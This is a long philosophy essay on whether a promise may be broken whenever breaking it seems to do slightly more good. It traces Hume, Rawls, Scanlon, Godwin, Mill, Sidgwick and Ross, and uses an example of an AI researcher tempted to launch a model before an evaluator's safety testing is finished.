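# Why a promise is not reopened case by case: Hume, Rawls, Scanlon and the argument from AI stakes

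## When may a promise be broken because breaking it seems best?

A promise places the person who makes it, the promisor, under a moral duty to the person who receives it, the promisee, to do what she promised. The belief that people ought to keep their promises is among the most widely held moral beliefs, but few people hold it without exceptions. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have disagreed about whether a promisor may break a promise because she now thinks that breaking it would have somewhat better results overall. In the disputed case, she gave her word freely, the promisee still wants her to keep it, and nothing has gone wrong. Some philosophers have thought that better results are a sufficient reason to break the promise, at least when she is right about them. Others have thought that a person who reasons this way has misunderstood what she did when she promised.

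### What a promise does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out that a promisor takes on her duty by choice and owes it only to the person she promised, whereas everyone has a duty not to injure others, owed to everybody, without having agreed to it. The duty to keep a promise also arises in an odd way. Someone who dents a neighbour's car has a duty to pay for the repair because she caused the damage, whether or not she wanted a duty, but someone who promises to pay for a neighbour's repair seems to acquire the duty just by saying so.

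At the same moment, the promisee gains what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a 1955 passage that the encyclopedia quotes, called a "temporary authority or sovereignty in relation to some specific matter". If Ana promises Ben a lift to the airport on Friday morning, it is now up to Ben whether she drives him there. Ana's sister may think, perhaps rightly, that Ana would do more good by spending the morning at the food bank, but the sister has no say in the matter. Hart distinguished the right a person has from what it is right to do, and Ben's right does not depend on the lift being the best use of Ana's Friday.

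The same authority explains why Ben can let Ana off, which philosophers call release. He gives up his claim that she do what she promised, and her obligation ends. Thomas Hobbes relied on this idea in the seventeenth century when he argued that a promise to oneself cannot bind, since "he that can bind, can release", and a person who can release himself at will was never bound. (Several recent philosophers think that promises to oneself can survive this argument.) When the promise is to someone else, only the promisee has this power, so Ana cannot release herself. If she stays away because she thinks more good would come of it, she takes back a decision she had given to Ben.

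Hart's description is not neutral, though. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, notes that philosophers who reject consequentialism often begin from the idea that a promisor transfers to the promisee a right to decide. A consequentialist, who thinks that only results matter, has to explain why breaking a promise is wrong without assuming that Ben has such a right.

### Four ways of not performing

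Suppose that Friday comes and Ana does not drive Ben to the airport. Whether she has done wrong depends a good deal on why.

Ben may have released Ana from her promise. Suppose he has found another lift and rings on Thursday to tell her not to bother. Her obligation then ends before Friday, so she breaks no promise. On the ordinary understanding, Ben must actually have given up his claim; it is not enough that he would have done so if Ana had asked.

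Or Ana may have a defence, a ground for not performing that people who understand promising already accept as part of it. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) treats promising as a practice, meaning an activity with public rules that set roles, moves and permitted defences, as in a game or a trial. On his account, a promisor may deliberate about whether one of the permitted defences fits her case. Some defences concern how the promise was made, for example if Ben threatened Ana or lied about why he needed the lift. Others concern what has happened since. Rawls allowed that a promisor might have a defence if keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, as it would if Ana could reach the airport only by driving through a flood. Nobody has written these defences down in a code, and Rawls conceded that people vary in how they understand them.

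A conflict with another duty is a different case. On her way to Ben's house, Ana comes across an injured cyclist, and no one else is there to help. Her promise still counts, but the cyclist's claim on her counts for more. Philosophers call the duty to keep a promise *pro tanto*, meaning that it is strict, since ignoring it is wrong when all else is equal, but a weightier duty can override it. Liberman contrasts such a duty with a mere reason. Good food is a reason to eat at a particular diner, but a person who eats elsewhere does nothing wrong. If she has promised to meet a friend there at noon, staying away is wrong unless she has a good excuse. Most people would add that if Ana stops for the cyclist, she still owes Ben a phone call and probably an apology.

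Now suppose there is no phone call from Ben, no flood and no cyclist. On Friday morning Ana weighs up her options. If she doesn't give Ben the lift, he will be annoyed and will have to pay for a taxi. But the food bank is short of hands, and her morning there would do slightly more good than the lift would, so she goes to the food bank. Ana has applied the case-by-case test, deciding whether to keep her promise by asking whether keeping it has the best results on this occasion. Under this test, even a slightly better result is enough reason to break a promise. If the lift had seemed better, Ana would have gone to the airport, but only for that reason, and she would have gone elsewhere if her forecast on Friday had been different.

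The two sides disagree only about the case-by-case test. People who think only results matter agree with their opponents that Ben can release Ana, that a promise obtained by fraud or coercion doesn't bind, and that the cyclist comes before the lift, but they explain these verdicts differently. Liberman reports an argument by the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah that the usefulness of satisfying expectations can explain most of the familiar limits on promising, including why fraud or coercion leaves no obligation, because promises without those limits would be less useful to everyone.

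Rawls warned against confusing the case-by-case test with the exception for extremely severe consequences. Both appeal to consequences, but severe hardship is a kind of exception that Ana and Ben could both have named on the day she promised, and it has a high threshold. The case-by-case test compares totals, so it can favour breaking the promise by any margin, however small.

Conflict with another duty can be hard to tell apart from the case-by-case test in the same way. If someone believes in a general duty to do as much good as possible, every better use of Friday morning creates a "duty" that competes with the promise, and Ana at the food bank can seem to be in the same position as Ana beside the cyclist. But a person can treat doing good as one duty among several and still give her promise weight of its own, so that a small gain elsewhere doesn't justify breaking it, whereas under the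 case-by-case test the promise has no weight beyond its effects.

### Results, rules and expected value

The case-by-case test fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend only on results. Utilitarianism is the version that judges results by well-being. Its two main forms treat promises very differently.

According to act consequentialism, an act is right if no alternative open to the agent has better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that a past fact, such as Ana's promise last week, can matter on this view only through its effects on the future. Ben was counting on Ana and has made no other arrangements, so he may miss his flight if she doesn't appear. Liberman also cites Jan Narveson's observation that a promisee benefits even before the promised act, from being able to look forward to it and plan around it.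 An act consequentialist will therefore tell Ana to drive to the airport in most versions of the story. Critics of the theory focus on the versions in which an act consequentialist would not.

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance has the best results. Hooker (2000), in *Ideal Code, Real World*, states more exactly that the expected overall value of people's generally internalizing the rules must be at least as great as for any alternative set. To decide what Ana ought to do on Friday, a rule consequentialist therefore compares a population brought up to keep promises, with some exceptions, to one brought up to keep them unless something slightly better turns up. If the stricter upbringing has better results, Ana ought to drive to the airport, even if the food bank would have been the better choice that morning.

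Act consequentialists reply that their theory gives a standard for what makes an act right, which need not also be a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) compares this to physics, which governs the flight of a golf ball even though a golfer need not calculate forces before she swings. It also claims that no serious philosopher now defends calculating consequences before every decision. The agent often lacks the information she would need, and collecting it may take more effort than the decision is worth. She may also miscalculate, particularly when she is in a hurry or her own interests are involved. And if everyone knew that everyone else decided this way, people might stop trusting one another's promises, although consequentialists disagree about whether this would happen.

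Most act consequentialists would therefore advise Ana to follow the rule about promises rather than calculate the consequences herself. The advice is sensible, but it rests largely on her being likely to misjudge them. If she knows that breaking the promise would do more good, act consequentialism still makes breaking it right and driving to the airport wrong. A promisor who is convinced that she is not mistaken this time therefore has, from her point of view, a reason to ignore the advice. Much of the later debate is about whether a promise can bind such a person, and if so, how.

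Uncertainty about results adds a further complication. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism gives the example of Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager; the bus crashes and the teenager dies. If actual results decide the matter, Alice acted wrongly, however little anyone could blame her. Many consequentialists prefer to judge acts by the results that a person could expect, and the usual measure is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the products. An act with one chance in a thousand of saving 5,000 lives, and otherwise of saving none, has an expected value of

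(0.001 × 5,000) + (0.999 × 0) = 5 lives.

By this measure it is better than an act that is certain to save four people, even though it will save nobody 999 times in a thousand. Consequentialism does not strictly require this measure. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, notes that people often associate the two, but that one can evaluate actions by their consequences without maximizing expected value. A consequentialist could therefore refuse to let very small probabilities decide what she does. Someone who accepts the measure without limit will find this hard to refuse if the possible outcome is big enough.

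### The researcher's promise

A researcher at an AI company decides when a new model goes on sale. He promises an outside evaluator that he will not launch it until she has finished testing it for dangerous behaviour, and she plans her work around his promise. Halfway through the test, he comes to believe that an early launch would lower the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by one in a million, say from 5 per cent to 4.9999 per cent, perhaps because the model would help other people defend themselves against attacks. May he launch it before she finishes?

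He can ask the evaluator to release him, and presumably should do that first, but suppose she refuses. Nobody threatened or deceived him when he promised. A catastrophe would be extremely severe, but the danger exists whether or not he keeps his word, and waiting for the test makes it only very slightly greater. Nobody is in the cyclist's position of having a specific claim to his help. He has a general concern for everybody's safety and an estimate. If he launches on that basis, he is applying the case-by-case test with expected value as his scale, and a catastrophe can be so bad that even a millionth of it looks like a great deal.

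The estimate is also his own, and nobody has checked it. The unfinished test is one of the few things that might show the model to be more dangerous than he thinks. But suppose his estimate is right.

David Hume argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that the researcher's word binds him because people have set up a convention of keeping their word, and that they gain from the convention as a whole even when keeping a particular promise brings no gain. For Rawls, promising is a practice whose rules may be justified by their good results, but those rules do not allow someone who has promised to defend breaking the promise on the ground that it was best on the whole.

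In *Promising*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) contrasts such explanations, which appeal to the rules of a social practice, with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Scanlon holds the second view. On his account, the researcher must keep his promise because he deliberately gave the evaluator an assurance she wanted, unless she consents to his breaking it or he has some special justification. This obligation does not depend on whether any practice of promising exists.

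Hume and Rawls rely on a practice and Scanlon does not, which affects who has a complaint if the researcher launches early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, Scanlon objected that on a practice view the injury falls on the convention and everyone who relies on it, when the obvious victim is the promisee. Hume and Rawls also differ from each other. Hume, according to the encyclopedia, used the convention to explain how promises can exist, and traced their moral force to sentiments that people develop once they see what the convention does for them. By the time of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls drew the moral force from the practice too. He argued that a person who accepts the benefits of a just practice and then ignores its rules free rides on others. Scanlon does not have to show that one broken promise damages or exploits a practice, but he has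 to explain what counts as a special justification, and why one chance in a million of averting a catastrophe should not be one.

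## Hume on promises as a human invention, 1739 to 1751

Hume set out his account of promising in *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a short section of the *Treatise*. He argues there that people without conventions could not understand what a promise was, and that even if they could, promising would put them under no duty. Cohon (2006) notes in *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind* that most philosophers before Hume believed a person could bind herself by a promise whether or not her society had any custom of promising. Hume replies by asking what would create the obligation without such a custom.

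### What happens in the promisor's mind

Suppose Ana promises Ben that she will drive him to the airport. A moment earlier she had no duty to drive him, and now she has one. Her words alone can't have created the duty, because someone who says them as an obvious joke, or without knowing what they mean, takes on no duty. Hume reasons that if promising works without any convention, the duty must come from something Ana does in her mind as she speaks, and he considers which mental act that could be.

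Ana's promise to drive Ben can't be just a resolution, because people drop resolutions without wronging anyone. It can't be a desire to drive him, because people can promise things while openly saying they don't want to do them. Nor can it be an act of willing the drive itself, because Hume thought that the will acts only on what a person is doing now, and the drive is not until Friday. Cohon adds a reason that doesn't depend on this theory of the will, which is that a liar who never meant to perform still owes what he promised. The only remaining possibility is that Ana wills the duty. Hume grants that people ordinarily talk this way, as when they say that their own consent binds them.

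Hume nevertheless thinks the idea absurd, because on his theory moral judgments rest on feelings. Ana has a duty to drive Ben if her failure to do so would displease people who consider it disinterestedly. To create a new duty by willing it, she would have to create a new feeling of disapproval by willing it, and Hume says that we can no more do this than change the motions of the heavens. Cohon compares Ana to someone who believes he has telekinetic powers. He can try to move a matchbox by willing it to move, but he will fail.

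Hume's argument may not persuade readers who think that reason discovers duties much as it discovers relations between numbers, so he added a footnote for them. As Cohon reconstructs it, the act of will would have to create a new relation in which that same act was one of the things related. Ana would then be willing her own act of willing, and her will would have no object. Cohon suspects that this circle may be harmless, so Hume's argument carries most weight with people who already share his view of morality.

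His argument from motives depends less on that view. Hume holds that no action can be a duty unless human beings have some motive for it besides the thought that it is a duty. A father looks after his children because he loves them, and people blame a neglectful father for lacking that love. Keeping promises has no such motive, since self-interest, affection and public spirit lead people to keep some promises and break others. Cohon points out that a trustworthy person repays a bank whose welfare means nothing to her, and would even repay a large loan from Hume's "profligate debauchee", who will use the money to harm himself. Hume concludes that if people did not think promises binding, they would feel no inclination to keep them.

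Hume holds that a duty requires an earlier motive, distinct from the desire to do one's duty. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume on the Artificial Virtues*, explains this requirement by imagining two lovers who each want only to satisfy the other's desires. Neither has a reason to do anything in particular until one of them wants something else. Similarly, a person who wants only to do her duty doesn't yet know what to do, and on Hume's theory an action becomes a duty because of the motive it shows. Hume finds no natural motive for keeping promises, so he calls promises "human inventions, founded on the necessities and interests of society". In his terms, fidelity to promises is an artificial virtue, one that exists only because people have set up a convention.

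### The two harvests

Hume thinks people need this invention because they care mainly about themselves and those close to them, while many of the exchanges that would benefit them are with strangers and can't be completed all at once. Rules of property help only a little, because they only let people swap things that are present and particular. Nobody can hand over a house twenty leagues away, ten bushels of corn not yet separated from the heap, or labour to be done tomorrow.

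Hume illustrates the difficulty with two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days, but they have no fondness for each other, and each knows this. If the second farmer helps today, the first will have his harvest in by tomorrow and will gain nothing more by returning the help. The second farmer foresees this and stays at home. Each then works alone, and both lose their harvests. This happens because the farmer who has to help first has no security that the other will return the help, not because either is unusually wicked or has misjudged the other.

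Hume thinks telling the farmers to be kinder would not help, because moralists and politicians cannot change human nature. They can only teach people to satisfy their selfish passions less directly. A farmer who expects to need help again next year already has some reason to return the help he gets this year. Promising makes this reason much more dependable. People settle on a form of words, and whoever uses it expresses a resolution to perform and accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails. If the first farmer says the words today, he will have something to lose if he does not help tomorrow. Cohon describes the promisor as leaving her eligibility to be trusted as a security deposit. Friends can still do each other favours without promising, and Hume thinks people invented the formula to distinguish self-interested exchanges from friendly ones.

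This account seems circular, because people could hardly have set up promising by promising to honour the words. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume explains how a convention can arise without a promise. Two men in a boat row together, each pulling because the other pulls, though neither has given his word. Hume says that languages and the use of gold and silver as money arose in the same way. Each person sees that he would gain if everyone followed the rule, lets the others know this, and follows the rule on condition that they do too.

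### Interest and moral feeling

Hume calls interest "the first obligation to the performance of promises". Interest may be enough in a small community, where everyone soon hears about a broken promise. In a large one, people lose sight of the harm their own breaches do, and someone who breaks her word can often find others who will still trust her. But people still notice the harm when others break promises. Through sympathy, Hume's name for our capacity to share the feelings we think others have, they share the victims' distress and disapprove even of breaches that do not harm them. They then extend this disapproval to their own conduct, and this moral feeling is Hume's second source of obligation. Parents and politicians strengthen it by teaching children and citizens that breaking promises is shameful.

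Hume argues that public interest has shaped our feeling that promises bind us, and his main example is a pair of promises made out of fear. A dangerously wounded man promises a surgeon money to cure him, and another man promises money to a robber. Hume does not think that force differs in any essential way from other motives of hope or fear, so if an act of will created the duty, both men would have to pay. Yet most people think that only the first must pay. Hume explains the difference by public interest and convenience, presumably because people are better off if the wounded can hire surgeons and robbers cannot collect on promises.

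One might object that the robber created the danger himself, whereas the surgeon found his patient already hurt, and that this explains the difference without any appeal to the public interest. Hume doesn't consider this objection. Even if he is right, he is explaining why a whole kind of promise fails to bind. His explanation doesn't allow the wounded man, once he has recovered, to keep the surgeon's fee because he has thought of a better use for it.

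Hume also holds that a man who says "I promise" while privately intending not to bind himself has the same duty as anyone else. He contrasts this with the Catholic doctrine that a priest who secretly withdraws his intention invalidates the sacrament. He says the theologians followed their reasoning to its conclusion, but people did not do so with promises, because nobody could rely on a promise that a private intention might cancel. A promisor who silently reserves the right to reconsider on Friday would seem to be bound in the same way.

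Scholars disagree about which of Hume's two sources makes keeping a promise a duty. The difficulty is that Hume says people still "feign" an act of willing the duty after they have set up the convention. Gauthier (1992) spells out the apparent problem in *Artificial Virtues and the Sensible Knave*. If every duty requires a motive other than the sense of duty, and keeping promises has no such motive, then keeping promises cannot be a duty, and anyone who keeps one out of duty is mistaken.

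To avoid this conclusion, Gauthier separates a real natural obligation from the moral obligation, which may be related to it. Cohon reports that, on Gauthier's reading, the natural obligation rests on self-interest. The convention redirects self-interest so that people gain by keeping promises, and they come to approve of the redirected motive because it benefits society. Moral feeling then serves as reinforcement for people who overlook their own interest.

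Cohon replies that Hume never says people approve of self-interest, redirected or not. A person who keeps her word only out of self-interest may be prudent, but that doesn't make her trustworthy. On Cohon's reading, moral disapproval itself, once parents and politicians have strengthened it, becomes the motive for keeping promises, and onlookers approve of people who have this motive. The convention determines what counts as keeping a promise, and moral feeling makes doing so a virtue. People still imagine that promisors create their duties by an act of will, because they expect every virtue to resemble kindness or parental love, which need no convention. Cohon compares fidelity to an artificial leg, which nobody is born with but which works as a leg.

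One difficulty with her reading is that it requires Hume to relax his rule that every virtue needs a motive other than the sense of duty. Sayre-McCord cites evidence that makes the puzzle less severe on any reading. In his own copy of the *Treatise*, Hume inserted the word "naturally" into a parallel passage about property, so that the passage denies only that people *naturally* have a motive for justice apart from its merit. Sayre-McCord thinks that the word belongs in the passage about promises too. If so, Hume left room for a motive that appears only once the convention exists, and it no longer follows that people who keep promises out of duty are mistaken. The correction does not settle whether that motive is interest or moral feeling. The answer affects what Hume can say to a promisor who could break her word with no risk of discovery. On Gauthier's reading, her natural obligation seems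 to weaken as that risk falls, but on Cohon's it need not.

### Why the rules do not bend

A critic could still ask why a promisor should keep a particular promise that does no good. Hume accepts that such cases exist. In his example from the section on property, a good man returns a large fortune to its owner, a miser or a "seditious bigot". Justice requires this, but it leaves the public worse off. A man may also ruin himself by an act of integrity and reasonably wish that the laws of justice had lapsed for a moment. Hume attributes the benefit to "the whole plan or scheme" rather than to these single acts, and he thinks that people cannot have the plan without its bad instances.

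Hume gives his reason in *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, the section after the one on promises. He imagines two people claiming the same estate, one of them rich, foolish, unmarried and his enemy, the other poor, sensible, with a large family, and his friend. Judging by these circumstances, Hume would do his utmost to get the estate for the second man, whether out of friendship or for the public good. But if everyone treated the rules of property this way, Hume says, the result would be "infinite confusion", because people are greedy and favour their own side. They have therefore agreed to restrain themselves by rules "unchangeable by spite and favour, and by particular views of private or public interest".

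Hume offers the example as evidence that the rules are artificial, since natural motives vary with the circumstances and these rules do not. He can also use it to reply to the case-by-case test, because keeping promises is one of the three laws on which he thinks the peace of society depends. He excludes particular views of the public interest as well as of private interest. Ana, who goes to the food bank because her morning will do more good there, is doing what Hume says people have agreed not to do, even though she is not acting from greed or spite. Rawls later claimed that his own account of rules agreed with Hume's.

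In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), usually called the second *Enquiry*, Hume says more about why public-spirited exceptions are as unwelcome as selfish ones. Someone who knew nothing of human nature, he suggests, might propose giving the most property to the most virtuous people, so that those with the best intentions had the most power to do good. An infinitely intelligent ruler could apply this rule, but human beings could not, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates his own. No definite rule would ever emerge, and society would break up. Hume recalls religious fanatics of the English civil wars who thought that only saints should inherit the earth, and who presumably did not think of themselves as selfish. A promisor who breaks her word whenever she judges that more good would come of it relies on her own judgment in much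 the same way.

The *Treatise* also argues against bending the rules on the ground that obligations have no degrees. A man who hires a horse for one day has as full a right to use it that day as its owner has on any other. Ben's claim to his lift likewise holds in full until something ends it, however busy the food bank gets. Hume admits that people find this hard to believe in everyday life. When two parties give an arbitrator a free hand, he usually finds some justice on both sides and splits the difference. Civil judges must decide for one side, and Hume says this often forces them to rely on "the most frivolous reasons in the world".

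But Hume's main argument has a gap. He compares a society that keeps its rules with one that has dissolved, and almost any set of rules would look good in that comparison. He does not consider a society whose members keep nearly all their promises and break one only when the gain is large and obvious. He also gives no reason to think that a single well-judged exception would cause the confusion he fears. His examples of the miser and the man ruined by his integrity suggest that such an exception might do some good.

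### Shipwreck, siege and famine

Although Hume calls the rules of justice inflexible in the *Treatise*, in the second *Enquiry* he describes conditions in which they lapse. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them, no matter who owned it. People in a besieged city need not starve out of respect for property. A good man who falls among ruffians, far from any government, may arm himself with any sword he can reach. In each case, Hume's reason is that the rules bind only because they preserve society and make people secure, so they stop binding where keeping them can no longer do that.

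Hume thinks promises would also be pointless at the opposite extreme, if everyone cared about other people as much as about himself. Nobody would bother to ask for a promise, since the other person would already want to help. The only exception would be where helping hurt the helper more than it benefited the person he helped, and then that person would be the first to tell him not to.

The emergencies in these passages concern property. Hume mentions promises nearby only to say that people ought to fulfil them carefully, for the sake of mutual trust. But he also says that fidelity and justice get their merit solely from their usefulness, so it is hard to see how he could suspend the rules of property in a famine and still hold people to every promise. A miller who has promised his flour to a merchant abroad presumably need not ship it while his own town starves.

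Hume's exceptions are very different from the case-by-case test. He is describing situations in which the rules have stopped being useful to anyone and everybody present can see this. Ana's choice between the airport and the food bank is not such a situation. Neither is that of the AI researcher who wants to launch early, because the people around him can still rely on one another's promises and still need to. Later philosophers wrote exceptions like Hume's into the rules themselves, as disaster clauses.

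Hume is not very careful about where the exceptions stop, though. He says that the public opens granaries without the owners' consent "even in less urgent necessities" than a siege. He later asks whether anyone hesitates, in extraordinary cases, to sacrifice private property to the public interest, and he cites the maxim that the safety of the people is the supreme law. He doesn't say how extraordinary a case must be or settle who decides. Magistrates open the granaries, but the shipwrecked decide for themselves, and Hume also defends people without a government who divide up bread by force in a famine. A promisor convinced that the public was in great danger could quote these passages in her defence, and would then be acting on the sort of private judgment that the *Treatise* rules out. All of Hume's clear examples are emergencies that anyone on the spot could recognise, but he never makes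 this a condition.

### The sensible knave

In the *Conclusion* to the second *Enquiry*, Hume introduces the "sensible knave", who accepts nearly everything Hume has said, including that society could not survive without rules of property and promising. But the knave also notices that a particular act of dishonesty may add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably harming society. He thinks honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but that the rule has many exceptions, and that the wisest person keeps the rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. The lesson of the two harvests gives him no reason to stop, because the farmer keeps his word to have his neighbours' trust next year, while the knave breaks his word only when he expects to keep that trust anyway.

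Hume concedes that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him. He then explains why honest people are not tempted. They feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and they value peace of mind and a clear conscience. They also often see knaves who meant to cheat only in moderation give in to a large temptation and lose their reputations for good. Even a knave who is never found out has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

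Hume's prediction that knaves will go too far is no doubt true of many of them, but a sufficiently careful knave can escape it. The rest of his reply depends on feelings that the knave may not have. Hume has given honest people good grounds for not envying the knave, but he has not shown that the knave has any reason to be honest. This is a serious omission by Hume's own standard, because a few paragraphs earlier he asks how a moral theory can be useful unless it shows that every duty is in each person's true interest.

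Gauthier believes that the knave does great damage to Hume's account. In Cohon's summary of his argument, Hume realised only in the second *Enquiry* that keeping a promise is sometimes against the promisor's interest, even counting her stake in the convention. Redirected self-interest then gives her no motive to keep it, and she can fall back only on the fiction that she willed a duty into existence, which collapses once she thinks about it. Gauthier concludes that human society "lacks any moral foundation". Baier, in *Artificial Virtues and the Equally Sensible Non-Knaves*, answers that someone who is not a knave has a different psychology, which makes it prudent for her to go on abhorring secret dishonesty. Baldwin (2004), in *Hume's Knave and the Interests of Justice*, denies that the knave passage requires any significant change to the account in the *Treatise*. Cohon thinks that a faithful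 person's motive never depended on each promise being profitable, so it survives when she discovers that one is not. Baier and Cohon explain how an ordinary decent person can understand the knave's reasoning and remain honest, but they don't supply an argument that would persuade the knave, which Hume admitted he could not find.

Hume's answers to the knave assume that he cheats for his own benefit. Hume tells him that money is worth less than he thinks and that he will dislike himself. Ana gains nothing by going to the food bank instead of the airport. She may feel no sense of treachery, and if she believes she will do more good at the food bank, her conscience may trouble her more for driving to the airport. Hume's argument about infinite confusion does apply to her, because it covers the public interest as well as the private. But she can reply, like the knave, that her one absence from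 the airport will cause confusion only for Ben.

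## Utilitarians and their critics on promises, 1793 to 1939

William Godwin would have had some sympathy with Ana's answer to Hume, that her one absence from the airport hurts nobody but Ben. Godwin was an English political philosopher who thought people should put every hour and every shilling to the use that does most good. In *Of Promises*, a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Political Justice* (1793) that he revised for later editions, he calls promises "an evil", though sometimes a necessary one.

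### Godwin's case against promising

Godwin attacks the theory of the social contract, which holds that citizens must obey their government because they have promised to. He asks why anyone should keep a promise, and thinks the only rational answer is that doing so promotes the welfare of intelligent beings. The same answer explains why people should tell the truth and help those in need, so these duties don't rest on a promise.

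Godwin also argues that promises get in the way of duty. If a person ought to do the promised act anyway, the promise only gives her a worse motive for doing it. If she ought not to do it, the promise pulls her away from what she should be doing. He thinks there are hardly any matters of no moral importance for promises to settle, because a conscientious person can scarcely find an hour in which she could not do some good.

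His other argument is that people learn more as time passes, so someone who commits himself today to what he will do in two months gives up using whatever he learns in between. Godwin compares him to a man who spends a fortune he has not yet received. When a master takes on a servant for a term of years, neither knows how the other will turn out, and Godwin asks why they should prevent themselves from acting on what they find out.

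The AI researcher who wants to launch early could borrow this argument, since he formed his estimate after he gave his word. But the evaluator asked for his promise so that her work would not depend on his later opinions. Godwin gives much more weight to what the promisor loses by binding himself than to what the promisee gains. He considers the objection that long projects need partners who can rely on each other, and replies that people need such pledges less often than they think and would learn to depend on their own efforts without them. A neighbour could still count on him for whatever help seemed reasonable at the time. This would not be enough for Hume's two farmers, even if both were honest, because an honest man may later decide that he has something better to do than return the help he received.

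Still, Godwin does not think that people may ignore the expectations they raise. Suppose a customer promises a writer £500 for a book, and the writer spends several months on it. Godwin says the customer would then rarely be justified in keeping the money for a better use. Everyone has a sphere of life that is his own to manage, and misleading the writer invades his sphere as much as force would. Godwin treats the writer's expectation as a kind of property. Others should not seize a man's property merely because they would use it better, but a starving man may take another's food. An expectation is a weaker claim than full ownership, so Godwin thinks it gives way sooner. He holds that people make every promise with an unspoken reserve for "unforeseen and imperious circumstances".

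This makes Godwin's view milder than his description of promises as an evil suggests. But he also says that a person ought to break any engagement she later finds a serious obstacle to her usefulness, unless the breach would greatly encroach on her neighbour's sphere. His example is a promise not to write against the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine. The promise therefore protects the promisee only insofar as he would be harmed by having relied on it. An announcement that led him to make the same plans would protect him equally well.

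### Rules as stored experience

Few later utilitarians were as hostile to promises as Godwin, and most had more respect for rules. George Berkeley, arguably the first rule consequentialist according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was their forerunner. He wrote in 1712 that people should frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but simply follow those rules in ordinary life.

The legal philosopher John Austin said something similar in lectures published in 1832, from which Rawls quotes at length. To the objection that nobody has time to calculate consequences before every act, Austin replied that we should base our rules on utility and our conduct on those rules. To judge an act, we should ask what would happen if people generally did acts of that class. This sounds like rule consequentialism, and writers often classify him that way. But he also described rules as handy summaries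 of what people have learned from many cases. He thought it would be absurd to treat a rule as inflexible in a comparatively rare kind of case, and that we should then set it aside and calculate the consequences as best we can. Hume, by contrast, had excluded private calculations about the public good and allowed the rules to lapse only in emergencies.

John Stuart Mill took much the same view as Austin. In *A System of Logic* he says that people make rules of conduct for the most numerous cases and should treat them as provisional, and in *Utilitarianism* he compares them to landmarks and direction-posts. A traveller has good reason to follow a signpost put up by people who know the road, but not if she can see the bridge ahead has fallen. If the rule about promises is a signpost of this kind, it gives no guidance to a promisor who is sure her case is unusual. In these passages, neither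 Austin nor Mill asks anyone else to decide whether it is.

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), also thought that ordinary moral rules contain a great deal of experience about what makes people happy. He looked more closely at exceptions. Some can be public, because everyone in similar circumstances could break the rule with good results, and in those cases people need a more exact rule. Other exceptions do good only because they are rare, or because nobody hears of them. Sidgwick concluded that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, or even to recommend to others. He saw that this opinion would itself do harm if it spread, and added that people who hold it should keep it fairly quiet.

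Sidgwick's conclusion follows from judging acts by their results, because publicity can change the results, but it is awkward, especially for promises. If Ben knew that Ana agreed with Sidgwick, he would have most reason to worry about the promises he could not check. Ana would therefore have to conceal her principle as well as her breaches. Sidgwick does not say that the concealment would always be worth the trouble, but he has no objection to it in principle.

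Rawls thought G. E. Moore was the first utilitarian to expressly state the case-by-case test, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore held that to say "I am morally bound to perform this action" is to say that the action will produce the greatest possible amount of good in the universe. Smart (1956) dates the doctrine earlier, attributing it to Jeremy Bentham and Sidgwick as well as Moore. He says all three treated "keep promises" as a mere rule of thumb.

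### Ross's thousand units

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) attacked Moore's definition in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*. He was arguing against ideal utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much good as possible and counts things like knowledge and virtue as good, alongside pleasure. Ross begins with how an ordinary person thinks about a promise. When such a person keeps his word because he thinks he ought to, he is usually thinking about his past promise. He has no opinion about whether keeping it will have the best possible consequences.

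Ross tested the theory with a numerical example, which the reference article *Ross, William David (1877-1971)* retells with names. Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, which will produce 1,000 units of good. He then realises that he could produce 1,001 by helping Belinda, to whom he has promised nothing. Ideal utilitarians must say that Ted ought to break his promise and help Belinda. Ross thought that this conflicts with common sense. Nobody can measure good so finely, but the example requires only that helping Belinda would do slightly more good. Ross adds that if the two acts would do equal good, he would not hesitate to keep the promise, whereas the theory gives him no reason to prefer either.

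A utilitarian might answer that common sense is wrong about Ted. Ross had no proof that it was right. He thought it as self-evident as a mathematical axiom that making a promise gives someone a moral claim on us, and he could only ask doubters to think again.

Ross thought that breaking a promise was sometimes justified. If he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and could prevent a serious accident by not going, he would think himself justified in staying away. A utilitarian would explain this by saying that preventing the accident does more good. Ross instead saw a conflict of duties, like Ana's when she comes across the injured cyclist, and thought the duty to relieve distress was more pressing. (He called such duties *prima facie*, where later philosophers say *pro tanto*.) On his view, doing good can outweigh a promise, but normally only when the good is very great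 and the promise comparatively trivial.

Nine years later Ross (1939), in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, a lecture from his *Foundations of Ethics*, made the comparison a little more exact. One can think of a promised benefit, he suggested, as *n* times as binding as an equal benefit that nobody has promised, where *n* is always greater than 1. If the promised act would produce *P* units of good and the alternative *A*, the promisor ought to keep her word unless

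*A* > *n* × *P*.

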